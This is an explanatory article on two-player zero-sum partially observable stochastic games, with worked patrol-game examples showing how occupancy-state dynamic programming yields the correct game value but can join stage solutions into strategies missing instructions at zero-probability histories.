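# Why joining stage-by-stage decision rules can leave a strategy incomplete in zero-sum games with hidden information

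## What are these games, and what must a strategy specify?

A two-player zero-sum partially observable stochastic game (zs-POSG) models a contest over several stages in which neither player sees the whole situation and whatever one player gains, the other loses. At each stage, both players act, the situation changes, partly by chance, and each player receives a private observation. Poker fits this model, as do security problems in which a defender patrols a site while an attacker looks for a way in. Researchers in game theory, planning and reinforcement learning study these games mainly to work out how a player can guarantee a certain average payoff against any opponent.

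Some methods solve such a game one stage at a time, as dynamic programming does, by solving the shorter problems that remain after each step. They compute the correct average payoff, but their instructions for the separate stages do not always combine into a strategy that guarantees it. Instructions may be missing or bad for observations that arise only when the opponent does something the calculation did not predict. Explaining how this can happen requires exact definitions of the game, a strategy and a guarantee.

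### The elements of the game

*HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) defines a zs-POSG by the elements in the table. The table illustrates them with a small patrol game, in which a guard (player 1) protects a site against an intruder (player 2).

| Element | Meaning | In the patrol game |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The situations the game can be in; neither player need see which one holds | Intruder outside, at the north gate, at the south gate, or at the fence |
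| Actions, A1 and A2 | What each player can do at a stage | North, south or fence, for both |
| Private observations, Z1 and Z2 | What each player alone learns after a stage | Guard: quiet or alarm. Intruder: nothing informative |
| Transition probabilities, P(s′, z1, z2 given s, a1, a2) | The chance of each next state and pair of observations | The intruder's first action fixes the intruder's position; the alarm sounds exactly when that position is the fence |
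| Reward, r(s, a1, a2) | The payment to player 1 at a stage; player 2 receives its negative | 0 at the first stage. At the second, +1 if the guard goes to the intruder's position, −1 for missing the intruder at a gate, −3 for missing the intruder at the fence |
| Horizon, H | The number of stages, t = 0 to H−1 | 2 |
| Starting belief, b0 | The probability of each state at t = 0 | Intruder outside, with probability 1 |

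The guard's action at stage 0 and the intruder's action at stage 1 have no effect in this game. Delage and colleagues also use actions with no effect to write Matching Pennies as a zs-POSG. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the sides match. In the zs-POSG version, player 1 chooses at the first stage and player 2 chooses at the second, and player 2 sees nothing in between.

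Definitions differ slightly. Many include a discount factor that shrinks later rewards; here it is 1 unless stated otherwise. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate set of public observations, but these can also be modeled by sending both players the same private signal. The two players' observations may be correlated. Both players know all the elements in the table, so they are uncertain only about the current state and what the other has seen and done.

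### Histories, decision rules and strategies

A player's *history* at stage t is the sequence of that player's own past actions and observations, which is all the information the player has when choosing an action. The number of histories grows quickly. With three actions and two observations, there can be 6 histories at stage 1 and more than 60 million at stage 10. In the patrol game, the guard's first action is idle, so we can treat it as fixed and label the guard's histories at stage 1 "quiet" and "alarm".

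A *decision rule* d1 maps each of player 1's histories h1 at one stage to probabilities over actions, and d1(a1 given h1) is the probability of action a1. A *strategy* π1 is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage from 0 to H−1. Player 2's decision rules d2, histories h2 and strategies π2 are defined in the same way.

Once both strategies are fixed, only chance remains, and the game has an expected total payoff to player 1:

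V(π1, π2) = the expected sum of r(s, a1, a2) over stages 0 to H−1.

This number describes a pair of strategies. To judge π1 alone we need to know how it fares against the opponent strategy that is worst for it. That is its *security level*:

L1(π1) = min over π2 of V(π1, π2).

For player 2, who wants the payoff to be low, the security level is L2(π2) = max over π1 of V(π1, π2). Finding a security level is a one-player problem. With π1 fixed, for example, player 2 only has to find a best response to an environment with known probabilities.

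### The game value and the two theorems behind it

The definitions imply that L1(π1) ≤ V(π1, π2) ≤ L2(π2) for any pair of strategies. The most that player 1 can guarantee is therefore never more than the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. Without randomisation, the two values may differ. For example, a guard who always goes north when all is quiet can lose 1 to an intruder who picks the south gate, and no deterministic plan guarantees the guard more than −1. An intruder with a deterministic plan can do no better than hold the guard to +1.

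Randomisation closes the gap. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns matrix games, in which each player picks one option from a finite list and a table gives the payoff. If both may randomise over their lists, then

max over π1 of L1(π1) = min over π2 of L2(π2) = v,

and v is the *game value*. A zs-POSG with a finite horizon is a matrix game of a very large kind. The options are whole plans, each of which fixes one action for every history, and there are finitely many of them. The minimax theorem therefore applies to players who draw a whole plan at random before the game starts and then follow it. Game theorists call such a draw a mixed strategy.

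The strategies defined above instead randomise afresh at each history. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, meaning that they never forget their own earlier actions or observations, then for every mixed strategy there is a strategy made of decision rules that produces the same probabilities over outcomes against every opponent, and conversely. To convert a mixed strategy into decision rules, the probability of action a1 at history h1 is set to the total weight of the plans that would have chosen the player's own past actions in h1 and would now choose a1, divided by the total weight of the plans that would have chosen those past actions. If the divisor is zero, the player's own choices prevent h1 from occurring whatever the opponent does, so the decision rule there can be chosen arbitrarily.

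Perfect recall matters here. A guard who makes two checks in one night might want to check the same gate both times, with an even chance of either gate. The guard can do this by drawing one of two whole plans at random. But a guard who has forgotten the first check by the time of the second, and draws afresh, will sometimes check different gates. In a zs-POSG, the history contains all of a player's own actions and observations, so perfect recall holds by construction. Escudie and colleagues join the two theorems in this way to conclude that every zs-POSG has a value in strategies made of decision rules.

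Specifying a strategy by its probabilities at each decision point can take far fewer numbers than assigning a probability to every deterministic plan. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts 64 deterministic plans but only six decision points for each player in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting. Each decision point has two actions, so six probabilities describe a strategy completely.

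The patrol game has value v = 0. The guard can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0 by going to the fence when the alarm sounds and otherwise going north or south with equal probability. An intruder at either gate then meets the guard half the time, for an average payoff of 0, and an intruder at the fence always meets the guard, for a payoff of +1. The intruder can hold the guard to an average of 0 by choosing between the two gates with equal probability.

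### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair (π1, π2) from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone:

V(π1′, π2) ≤ V(π1, π2) ≤ V(π1, π2′) for all π1′ and π2′.

This notion is much stronger in zero-sum games than in general games, where there can be many equilibria with different payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the two inequalities together amount to L1(π1) = V(π1, π2) = L2(π2), so all three equal v. Each player's equilibrium strategy therefore secures the value whatever the opponent plays.

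*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is v − L1(π1) for player 1 and L2(π2) − v for player 2. It is never negative, and a strategy is *safe* when its exploitability is zero. The two players' exploitabilities add up to L2(π2) − L1(π1), which can be computed without knowing v. This is useful because v is often what one is trying to find. A guard who goes to the fence on an alarm but otherwise always goes north has a security level of −1 and so an exploitability of 1.

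Results against a particular opponent are a poor measure of a strategy. In Kuhn poker, the game's value to the player who acts first is −1/18 of a chip per hand. Garrido-Merchán evaluates a trained first player by how far its earnings against a best response fall below that value, not by what it earned against its training partner.

### The same games drawn as trees

Much of the work on poker uses another description, the *extensive-form game*. This is a tree in which each node is a point where a player or chance moves, each edge is an action, and each endpoint has a payoff. Nodes that the acting player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and a strategy assigns one set of action probabilities to each information set. In the patrol game, the intruder moves at the root, and three nodes for the guard follow. The two gate nodes share an information set because the guard hears nothing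 in either case, and the fence node has its own. These information sets correspond to the histories "quiet" and "alarm", and in general a player's information sets correspond to that player's action-observation histories. In a tree, one player moves at a time, while in a zs-POSG both move at once. Garrido-Merchán explains how to translate between them. Simultaneous moves become moves in a fixed order, with information sets that keep the later player from seeing the earlier choice. A turn-taking game becomes a zs-POSG in which the waiting player has only an empty action. Delage and colleagues note that the equivalence covers a large class of "well-behaved" extensive-form games. Results about information sets that play never reaches therefore carry over to histories with probability zero.

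### Complete strategies

By definition, a strategy has a decision rule for every stage, and on a strict reading each rule covers every history. But a solver may return rules that cover only the histories expected to occur, and we need to know when these are enough.

A *complete strategy* gives an instruction at every history that some opponent could bring about while the player follows it. It needs no instruction at histories that the player's own rules exclude. The security level is the minimum of V(π1, π2) over all opponent strategies π2, so V(π1, π2) must be defined for each of them. Its value depends on what π1 prescribes at every history that occurs with positive probability when the opponent plays π2. If one of these instructions is missing, the security level is undefined, and the player has only a partial plan that could be completed into any of several strategies.

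Suppose the guard's rule is to choose between the gates with equal probability when all is quiet, but the rule doesn't cover what to do after an alarm. If the intruder chooses only between the gates, the expected payoff is 0 and the omission doesn't matter, but if the intruder climbs the fence, the payoff is undefined. Let f be the probability that the guard goes to the fence on hearing the alarm. The payoff against the climber is then f − 3(1 − f) = 4f − 3, so the security level is the smaller of 0 and 4f − 3. It equals the game value only if f is at least 3/4. With f = 0, the guard's exploitability is 3.

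The alarm never sounds when the intruder plays the equilibrium strategy, but whether the guard's strategy belongs to an equilibrium still depends on how the guard responds to the alarm. If f is below 3/4, the intruder would gain by switching to the fence, so the pair of strategies fails the second inequality above. The guard's response does not have to be optimal. A guard who goes to the fence with probability 0.8 forgoes some payoff against a climber but still secures the value of the game.

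### Shapley's games, where nothing is left blank

Stage-by-stage solution began with games in which this difficulty does not arise. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which both players see the current state before they act. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe these as the first general dynamic model of a game. The original games had finitely many states and actions, and some chance of ending at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Shapley proved that each such game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

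The method is easiest to follow with a fixed horizon. Let Vₜ(s) be the value of what remains of the game at stage t in state s, and set it to 0 once the last stage is over. Then, working backwards,

Vₜ(s) = val( r(s, a1, a2) + the sum over s′ of P(s′ given s, a1, a2) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ),

where val stands for the value of the matrix game whose rows are player 1's actions, whose columns are player 2's, and whose entries are the expression in brackets. Each entry is today's reward plus the expected value of what follows.

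Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof that this works. Player 1 can play an optimal mix in the matrix game at the current state, then an optimal strategy for the remaining game. Whatever player 2 does now, the expected reward plus the value of the continuation is at least val. Player 1 secures that continuation value from the next stage on, and so guarantees val. By the same argument, player 2 can hold the expected payoff to at most val, so val is the value of the game.

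In the version without a last stage, a discount factor serves as the chance of stopping, and the values of the states solve one set of equations. Garrido-Merchán works through a case with two states and a discount factor of 0.9, in which the state switches at every step whatever the players do. The game at state 0 is Matching Pennies, which has value 0. The game at state 1 has rows (0, 3) and (2, −1) and value 1. The equations V(0) = 0.9·V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9·V(0) then give V(0) ≈ 4.74 and V(1) ≈ 5.26. Player 1 guarantees these amounts by choosing each row with probability one half in both states.

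The same example shows that a payoff between two particular strategies can be misleading. If player 1 instead chooses the first row with probability 0.8 everywhere, and player 2 chooses the first column with probability 0.25 everywhere, player 1 gets about 6.71 from state 0, well above the value. But a best-responding opponent would limit player 1's strategy to −0.6 per visit to state 0 and 0.4 per visit to state 1, for a total of about −1.26. The strategy's exploitability is 6.

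Shapley's calculation solves a matrix game at every state, including states that optimal play never visits. Suppose that cameras let the guard see whether the intruder is at the north gate, the south gate or the fence. In the matrix game for each position, the guard's optimal choice is to go where the intruder is, and each game is worth +1. All three positions are now equally bad for the intruder, so a solver may return a strategy in which the intruder always picks the north gate. The guard still has good instructions for the other two positions, because the solver had to value them before it could compare the intruder's options. If the intruder climbs the fence after all, both players see the new state, and the solution already computed for it is optimal from there on, regardless of how play reached it.

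Without the cameras, the guard cannot observe the state. When all is quiet, the value of going north depends on how likely the intruder is to be there, which depends on the decision rule the intruder used at the previous stage. Stage-by-stage methods for zs-POSGs therefore replace the state with the *occupancy state*, a probability distribution over hidden states and both players' histories.

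## How is such a game solved one time step at a time?

Dynamic programming needs a description of the current situation that determines the problem still to be solved. In Shapley's games, the state is such a description. Delage and colleagues explain why, with hidden information, neither one player's history nor the pair of both players' histories is enough.

One player's history leaves out the probabilities with which the opponent has been choosing actions. When all is quiet, going north earns the guard an average of 0.6 if the intruder picks the north gate with probability 0.8 and the south gate with probability 0.2, but an average of 0 if the intruder is equally likely to pick either gate.

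The pair of histories determines the chances of what comes next, given both players' decision rules, but neither player can choose a separate action for each pair, because neither sees the other's history. Solving each pair separately would send the guard to wherever the intruder is and make it look as if the guard could always earn +1, although the game's value is 0. The guard needs a single instruction for "quiet", and how good that instruction is depends on the probabilities of all the pairs that contain this history.

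Those probabilities depend on the decision rules that both players have used so far. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers, 2016) therefore first defines the value of the remaining game as a function of the whole list of past rules. This list grows with every stage, and some of its details do not affect the future. For example, two lists that differ only at histories that never occur leave the same problem to solve. Wiggers and colleagues then replace the list with the probability distribution it produces.

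### The central planner and the occupancy state

Neither player knows all the past rules, because the opponent's rules are secret. The method therefore takes the viewpoint of an imagined *central planner*, who chooses both players' decision rules before the game begins. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) describes this planner as a trusted third party who plans for all the players at once. *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) calls the planner blind, meaning that it never learns what the players see or do. The planner chooses a pair of rules for stage 0, computes the probabilities of the resulting situations, chooses rules for stage 1, and so on. It doesn't need to know which history will occur, because a decision rule already contains an instruction for each history.

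The planner's summary of the past at stage t is the *occupancy state*:

σₜ(s, h1, h2) = the probability that the state is s and the players' histories are h1 and h2, given b0 and the decision rules for stages 0 to t−1.

Wiggers and colleagues call their version a plan-time sufficient statistic. It contains only the probability of each pair of histories. This loses no information, because the probability of each state given both histories follows from the elements of the game.

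Once the planner has chosen d1 and d2 for stage t, the next occupancy state, written T(σₜ, d1, d2), follows from this formula:

σₜ₊₁(s′, (h1, a1, z1), (h2, a2, z2)) = d1(a1 given h1) · d2(a2 given h2) · the sum over s of σₜ(s, h1, h2) · P(s′, z1, z2 given s, a1, a2).

Here (h1, a1, z1) is the history h1 extended by player 1's latest action and observation. The formula multiplies the probability of being in state s with these histories, the probability that the players then take these actions, and the probability that the new state and observations follow. It sums this product over s because several old states can lead to the same new state and observations.

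The expected reward at the stage is

r(σₜ, d1, d2) = the sum over s, h1, h2, a1 and a2 of σₜ(s, h1, h2) · d1(a1 given h1) · d2(a2 given h2) · r(s, a1, a2).

Earlier decision rules enter these formulas only through σₜ, so a planner who knows σₜ can forget them.

At stage 0 of the patrol game, the intruder is outside and both histories are empty, so σ₀ puts probability 1 on a single situation. Suppose that under the intruder's rule, the intruder chooses the north gate with probability 0.5, the south gate with probability 0.3 and the fence with probability 0.2. If we leave out the guard's idle first action, the next occupancy state, σ₁, has three entries. Each entry is the product of the probability in σ₀, the probability of the intruder's choice under the rule and the transition probability.

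| State | Guard's history | Intruder's history | Probability in σ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| North gate | Quiet | Went north | 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| South gate | Quiet | Went south | 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Fence | Alarm | Went to the fence | 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

Suppose the guard's rule for stage 1 is to go to the fence on an alarm, and otherwise to go north with probability 0.7 and south with probability 0.3. The expected reward is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.7) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The guard's best rule at this σ₁ is to go north when all is quiet and to the fence on an alarm, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4.

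The planner couldn't replace the table with a separate set of probabilities for each player. The alarm sounds with probability 0.2, and the intruder goes to the fence with probability 0.2. Since the two always happen together, the probability of both is 0.2, not the 0.04 that multiplying the separate probabilities would give.

### The occupancy Markov game and its Bellman equation

These formulas define a new game, the *occupancy Markov game*. Its states are occupancy states, its actions are decision rules, its reward is r(σ, d1, d2) and its next state is T(σ, d1, d2). Its transitions are deterministic. Chance still affects what happens to the guard and the intruder, but the current occupancy state and the decision rules determine the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A strategy in the new game is a sequence of decision rules, as in the original, and each pair of strategies has the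 same expected payoff in both games. Delage and colleagues conclude that the two games have the same value and the same equilibria.

The construction also covers simpler games. According to *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), an occupancy state represents an ordinary state when the players can observe everything, as in Shapley's games. It becomes a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states, when all actions and observations are public or when only one player lacks information.

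Let V*ₜ(σ) be the value of what remains of the game at stage t when the occupancy state is σ, and set it to 0 once the last stage is over. Then

V*ₜ(σ) = max over d1, min over d2 of [ r(σ, d1, d2) + γ · V*ₜ₊₁(T(σ, d1, d2)) ],

where γ is the discount factor. This is a *Bellman equation*, named after Richard Bellman, who introduced the principle behind it in the 1950s for problems with a single decision-maker. Like Shapley's equation, it adds the reward at the current stage to the value of what follows.

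The patrol game takes two steps to solve in this way. Write pN, pS and pF for the probabilities with which the intruder chooses the north gate, the south gate and the fence. At stage 1, only the guard's action matters. The guard should go to the fence on an alarm, for a payoff of +1, and otherwise to the likelier gate. This gives

V*₁(σ₁) = |pN − pS| + pF.

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the value is 0.4, as above. Stage 0 has no reward, so the intruder chooses the rule that minimizes V*₁. The minimum is 0, the game value found earlier, and it occurs at pN = pS = 1/2 and pF = 0.

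To find this minimum, the planner had to know V*₁ at every σ₁ the intruder could bring about. There are infinitely many, because the probabilities in a decision rule vary continuously. In Shapley's games, a solver can work backwards through a finite list of states, but here, as Wiggers and colleagues point out, the best rules for the last stage depend on σ, which depends on earlier rules the solver has not yet chosen.

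For any one σ, the last stage is a *Bayesian game*, a one-shot game in which each player has some private information, in this case a history. Linear programming solves such games. Earlier stages do not reduce to Bayesian games in the same way. The value of what follows them depends on the whole distribution that the two decision rules produce, so no table of payoffs for histories and actions can express it.

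### Why the equation holds

The proof for Shapley's games relies on both players seeing the state from which the rest of the game begins. Neither player sees σ, so it isn't obvious that the game remaining from σ has a value, or that the values at successive stages are consistent with each other. Wiggers and colleagues used both facts implicitly, and Delage and colleagues prove them without assuming that past decision rules are public.

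They first show that the minimax theorem holds in the game remaining from any σ. The theorem applies when the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but the payoff generally isn't linear when strategies are made of decision rules, because probabilities from different stages multiply. Delage and colleagues illustrate this with a single player who starts at 0, takes two steps of +1 or −1, and earns 1 for finishing at +2 or −2. Always stepping up and always stepping down each earn 1. Choosing each step with equal probability is halfway between these two strategies, but it earns only 0.5.

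Mixed strategies restore the linearity, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is the weighted average of the payoffs of the plans it mixes. Delage and colleagues consider only mixed strategies whose earlier stages are consistent with σ. Averaging two of these gives another, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. They then extend Kuhn's theorem to the remaining game, which lets them convert the mixed strategies back into decision rules. The value V*ₜ(σ) therefore exists, and the maximum and minimum that define it can be taken in either order.

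The other part of the proof rearranges maxima and minima. Let c1 and c2 be the players' strategies from stage t+1 onwards. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation contains V*ₜ₊₁, and replacing V*ₜ₊₁ with its definition gives four maxima and minima in a row. The proof changes their order but always applies them to the same quantity, the total expected reward from stage t onwards.

| Order of operations | Reason |
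|---|---|
| max d1, min d2, max c1, min c2 | Definition of V*ₜ₊₁ |
| max d1, min d2, min c2, max c1 | The minimax theorem at stage t+1 |
| max d1, min (d2, c2), max c1 | Two neighbouring minima make one |
| max d1, max c1, min (d2, c2) | The minimax theorem again, for each choice of d1 |
| max (d1, c1), min (d2, c2) | Two neighbouring maxima make one |

The last line is the definition of V*ₜ(σ), so the equation holds. The swaps preserve the value, though not necessarily the strategies that attain it.

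### Concave for one player, convex for the other

A solver can't store a value for every occupancy state because there are infinitely many. It needs to infer the values at new states from those it has already computed, and knowing the shape of V* helps with this.

Wiggers and colleagues find part of this shape by splitting σ into two factors. Player 1's *marginal* is the probability of each of player 1's histories h1. The *conditional* is the probability of each of player 2's histories h2 given h1. They prove that V* is concave in player 1's marginal if the conditional is fixed. Similarly, V* is convex in player 2's marginal if the probabilities of h1 given h2 are fixed.

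To see why, fix player 2's strategy for the rest of the game. Player 1 can then work out a best response separately at each history h1, using the conditional to judge what player 2 may have seen and done. If ν(h1) is the expected payoff of this best response, player 1 earns

the sum over h1 of (probability of h1) · ν(h1),

which is linear in the marginal. Player 2 chooses the strategy that makes this sum smallest, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is concave. With the roles reversed, player 1 chooses the maximum of a set of linear functions, which is convex.

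The patrol game shows the convex side. If the guard goes north when all is quiet and to the fence on an alarm, the payoff is pN − pS + pF. If the guard goes south when all is quiet and to the fence on an alarm, the payoff is pS − pN + pF. V*₁ is the larger of these payoffs, so its graph is a valley with its floor along the line pN = pS.

The two-stage Matching Pennies described earlier illustrates the concave side. Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses heads. Player 1's expected payoff is 2p − 1 if player 2 chooses heads and 1 − 2p if player 2 chooses tails. The value is the smaller of the two, −|2p − 1|, which peaks at 0 when p = 1/2.

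Solvers for problems with one decision-maker and a hidden state already use this kind of structure. In these problems, the value is a convex function of the belief state, and a solver can store a finite set of linear functions, one for each plan it has found. Each function is a lower bound on the value at every belief, because the decision-maker could always follow the corresponding plan.

In a zs-POSG, a strategy for player 1 likewise gives a lower bound at every occupancy state with the same probabilities of h1 given h2. For example, the plan to go north when all is quiet and to the fence on an alarm is best when the intruder's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they change to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the stored function immediately gives a lower bound of 0 on the value. Adding the function for the southern plan raises this bound to 0.4, the exact value.

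Two linear functions are enough to describe V*₁ everywhere in the patrol game because the intruder's rule can't change how the guard's history depends on the intruder's. The guard hears the alarm if the intruder goes to the fence and hears nothing otherwise, whatever the intruder's rule. In general, the probabilities of h1 given h2 do not depend on player 2's latest decision rule, but they do depend on player 1's. As player 1's rules vary, infinitely many conditionals can arise, and the theorem of Wiggers and colleagues doesn't relate the values at one conditional to those at another.

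Delage and colleagues therefore add a limit on how steeply V* can change. Measure the distance between two occupancy states by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. Without discounting, their values at stage t differ by at most this distance multiplied by

½ · (H − t) · (highest reward − lowest reward).

At stage 1 of the patrol game, the multiplier is ½ × 1 × (1 − (−3)) = 2. Moving 0.01 of probability from one situation to another shifts the occupancy state by a distance of 0.02, so it can change the value by at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The same bound applies to any two occupancy states at the same stage, but Cunha and colleagues caution that such bounds can generalise poorly. They prove a stronger property, that the value function of a zs-POSG is convex over occupancy states in suitable coordinates.

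Even when the shape of V* is known, the number of coordinates needed to represent the occupancy state grows exponentially with the horizon (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026, *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*). If each player has three actions and two observations, each has about 60 million possible histories at stage 10, and these can form about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

### Why the same method gives a team its plan

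The central planner comes from research on decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), which model teams whose members share one payoff but each see only part of the situation. Buffet and colleagues credit Daniel Szer and co-authors with the planner's viewpoint, and Jilles Dibangoye and co-authors with the proof that the occupancy state is sufficient for planning in teams. The Bellman equation for a team is the one above with a single maximum over both d1 and d2.

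For a team, this calculation gives an optimal joint strategy as well as the right value. Garrido-Merchán restates the theorem of Dibangoye and co-authors that the planner's optimal policy provides such a strategy. The planner can give each member a list of decision rules before the game, and since all members want the same outcome, none gains by deviating. The occupancy states that the planner predicted then arise.

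Suppose the intruder is instead a courier whom the guard wants to meet, and both receive the guard's payoff. The planner tells the courier to go to the north gate and the guard to go north when all is quiet. They always meet and earn +1, the highest possible payoff. The plan doesn't need to cover what the guard should do after hearing the alarm, because the courier won't go to the fence.

Planning for a team is simpler in two other ways. Buffet and colleagues note that deterministic rules suffice for a team, so the planner chooses from a finite set at each stage, while players in a zero-sum game generally need to randomise. A team's value function is also convex over all occupancy states, because the expected payoff of any joint plan is linear in σ and the planner picks the best plan.

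In a zero-sum game, nobody can expect the intruder to follow an assigned rule. The guard can do the planner's calculation for both players, but the intruder's part of the result is only a prediction. Neither player observes the occupancy state during play. A guard who hears nothing can't tell whether the intruder chose between the gates with equal probability or with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Unlike a player in Shapley's games, who sees the current state, the guard can only apply the solution for the occupancy state that the planner predicted, even if that prediction is wrong.

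The value and the strategies therefore need separate treatment. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) considers games in which one player has complete information and the other may not. Its dynamic program gives the game's value and an equilibrium strategy for the better-informed player. For zs-POSGs in general, Escudie and colleagues showed in 2025 that the central planner's value is correct for both players, but they note that the planner is not designed to produce a safe strategy for either.

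## How does joining the stage solutions leave histories without instructions?

Solving the Bellman equation at an occupancy state gives a *stage solution*, the pair of decision rules that solves the game remaining from there. Buffet and colleagues describe how to build whole strategies from these pairs. The planner solves the stage at σₜ, uses the resulting rules d1 and d2 to compute the next occupancy state T(σₜ, d1, d2), and appends the solution for that state. Starting at σ₀ and continuing to the last stage gives each player one rule per stage.

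The joined rules have the form of a strategy, but each rule is computed at a single occupancy state. That computation determines what to do only at histories that have positive probability under that state.

### Histories with probability zero

Suppose σₜ gives probability zero to h1, one of player 1's histories. Every term for h1 in the expected reward contains a factor σₜ(s, h1, h2), so all these terms are zero. The same factor appears in the formula for the next occupancy state, so h1 adds nothing to the value of later stages either. Player 1 could therefore do anything at h1 without changing the quantity the planner is maximising.

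Some methods therefore leave h1 out. Buffet and colleagues restrict the planner to decision rules defined over histories with non-zero probability in the current occupancy state. The linear program that Escudie and colleagues used to compute decision rules in 2025 likewise has variables only for histories reachable in the current occupancy state. This keeps the program small, which matters when a stage can have millions of histories.

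Other programs include h1 but don't determine its instruction. In the linear program of Delage and colleagues, player 1's action probabilities must sum to 1 at every history of the stage. At a history with probability zero, nothing else constrains them. A solver that returns a corner of the feasible set, as the simplex method does, will then put all the probability on one action, and its choice of action doesn't depend on the game. Delage and colleagues also store a bound on what player 1 can earn at each history. The formula for this bound divides by the probability of the history, so the bound is undefined at h1.

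Kuhn's conversion also leaves some histories without instructions, but only those that the player's own choices rule out. In an occupancy state, a history can also have zero probability because of the choices the planner predicted for the opponent, and the opponent may choose differently.

### A game with a missing instruction

In the patrol game, the joined strategy has no instruction for what to do after the alarm, but the missing instruction is easy to guess because the alarm reveals where the intruder is. In the next game, player 1 can tell that player 2 has deviated but not how, and neither of player 1's actions is safe on its own.

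At t = 0, player 2 picks L, R1 or R2. Player 1 then observes "left" after L and "right" after R1 or R2. At t = 1, player 1 picks a or b, and the game ends.

| Player 2's choice | Player 1 observes | Payoff to player 1 from a | Payoff to player 1 from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Left | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | Right | +1 | −3 |
| R2 | Right | −1 | +5 |

Player 1's action at t = 0 and player 2's action at t = 1 have no effect. Player 1 therefore has two histories that matter at t = 1, "left" and "right".

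To solve the game backwards, let w1 and w2 be the probabilities with which player 2 picks R1 and R2, so that L has probability 1 − w1 − w2. Let p be the probability that player 1 picks a after observing "right". The payoff after "left" is always 0, so the expected payoff is

w1 · (p − 3(1 − p)) + w2 · (−p + 5(1 − p)) = p · (4w1 − 6w2) − 3w1 + 5w2.

This is linear in p, so player 1 can maximise it by always picking a, which gives w1 − w2, or always picking b, which gives −3w1 + 5w2. The value at t = 1 is the larger of the two:

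V*₁(σ₁) = max(w1 − w2, −3w1 + 5w2).

The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is

0.8 · (w1 − w2) + 0.2 · (−3w1 + 5w2) = 0.2 · (w1 + w2).

V*₁ is therefore at least 0.2(w1 + w2), which is positive whenever player 2 picks R1 or R2 with positive probability. At t = 0, player 2 minimizes V*₁ by playing L for certain, so the value of the game is 0.

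The planner now joins the rules. The predicted occupancy state at t = 1 puts all its probability on L and the history "left". With w1 = w2 = 0, the term containing p vanishes from the expected payoff. Player 1's joined strategy consists of an idle action at t = 0 and an arbitrary choice between a and b after "left", with no instruction for what to do after "right".

Player 2 prefers L only because player 1 would earn a positive amount on average by responding well to "right". Once the planner has chosen L, that response no longer affects the calculation, and the strategy omits it.

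### What player 1 needs to do after "right"

If player 1 picks a with probability p after observing "right", the expected payoff is

- p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 if player 2 picked R1, and
- −p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 6p if player 2 picked R2.

The payoff after L is 0, so the strategy's security level is the smallest of 0, 4p − 3 and 5 − 6p. It equals the game value only if neither of the last two is negative, so the strategy is safe exactly when 3/4 ≤ p ≤ 5/6. At p = 0.8, player 1 earns 0.2 after either deviation.

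The interval covers only a twelfth of the possible values of p. If player 2 picks whichever of R1 and R2 is better for them, always picking a loses 1 and always picking b loses 3. A linear program that leaves p undetermined and returns a corner of the feasible set will produce one of these two rules. Choosing a and b with equal probability isn't safe either, because the payoff after R1 is then −1.

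### The rules that the planner leaves behind

To find that L is best, the planner also needed the values of V*₁ at other occupancy states. Most of the stage solutions at those states do contain an instruction for "right".

| Probabilities of L, R1 and R2 | Expected payoff from a | Expected payoff from b | Instruction at "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | None, or arbitrary |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | a |
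| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | b |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | b |
| 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Any mixture of a and b |

Joining keeps only the rule from the first row, because that row's occupancy state follows from player 2's predicted choice. Player 1 can't look up the correct row during play, because observing "right" shows that player 2 did not pick L but doesn't reveal the ratio of w1 to w2, on which the best response depends.

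No row singles out a safe instruction either. The rules for the second, third and fourth rows are deterministic and therefore unsafe. In the last row, R1 and R2 are in the ratio 3 to 2, so a and b earn the same and every p is optimal, including p = 0.8. Each rule is a best response to one particular distribution, but player 1 needs a single rule that holds up against all of them.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) make a similar general objection in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*. They point out that the central planner chooses decision rules as if it observed the occupancy state, which is hidden from the players, so the equilibria of the planner's game no longer correspond to those of the original game.

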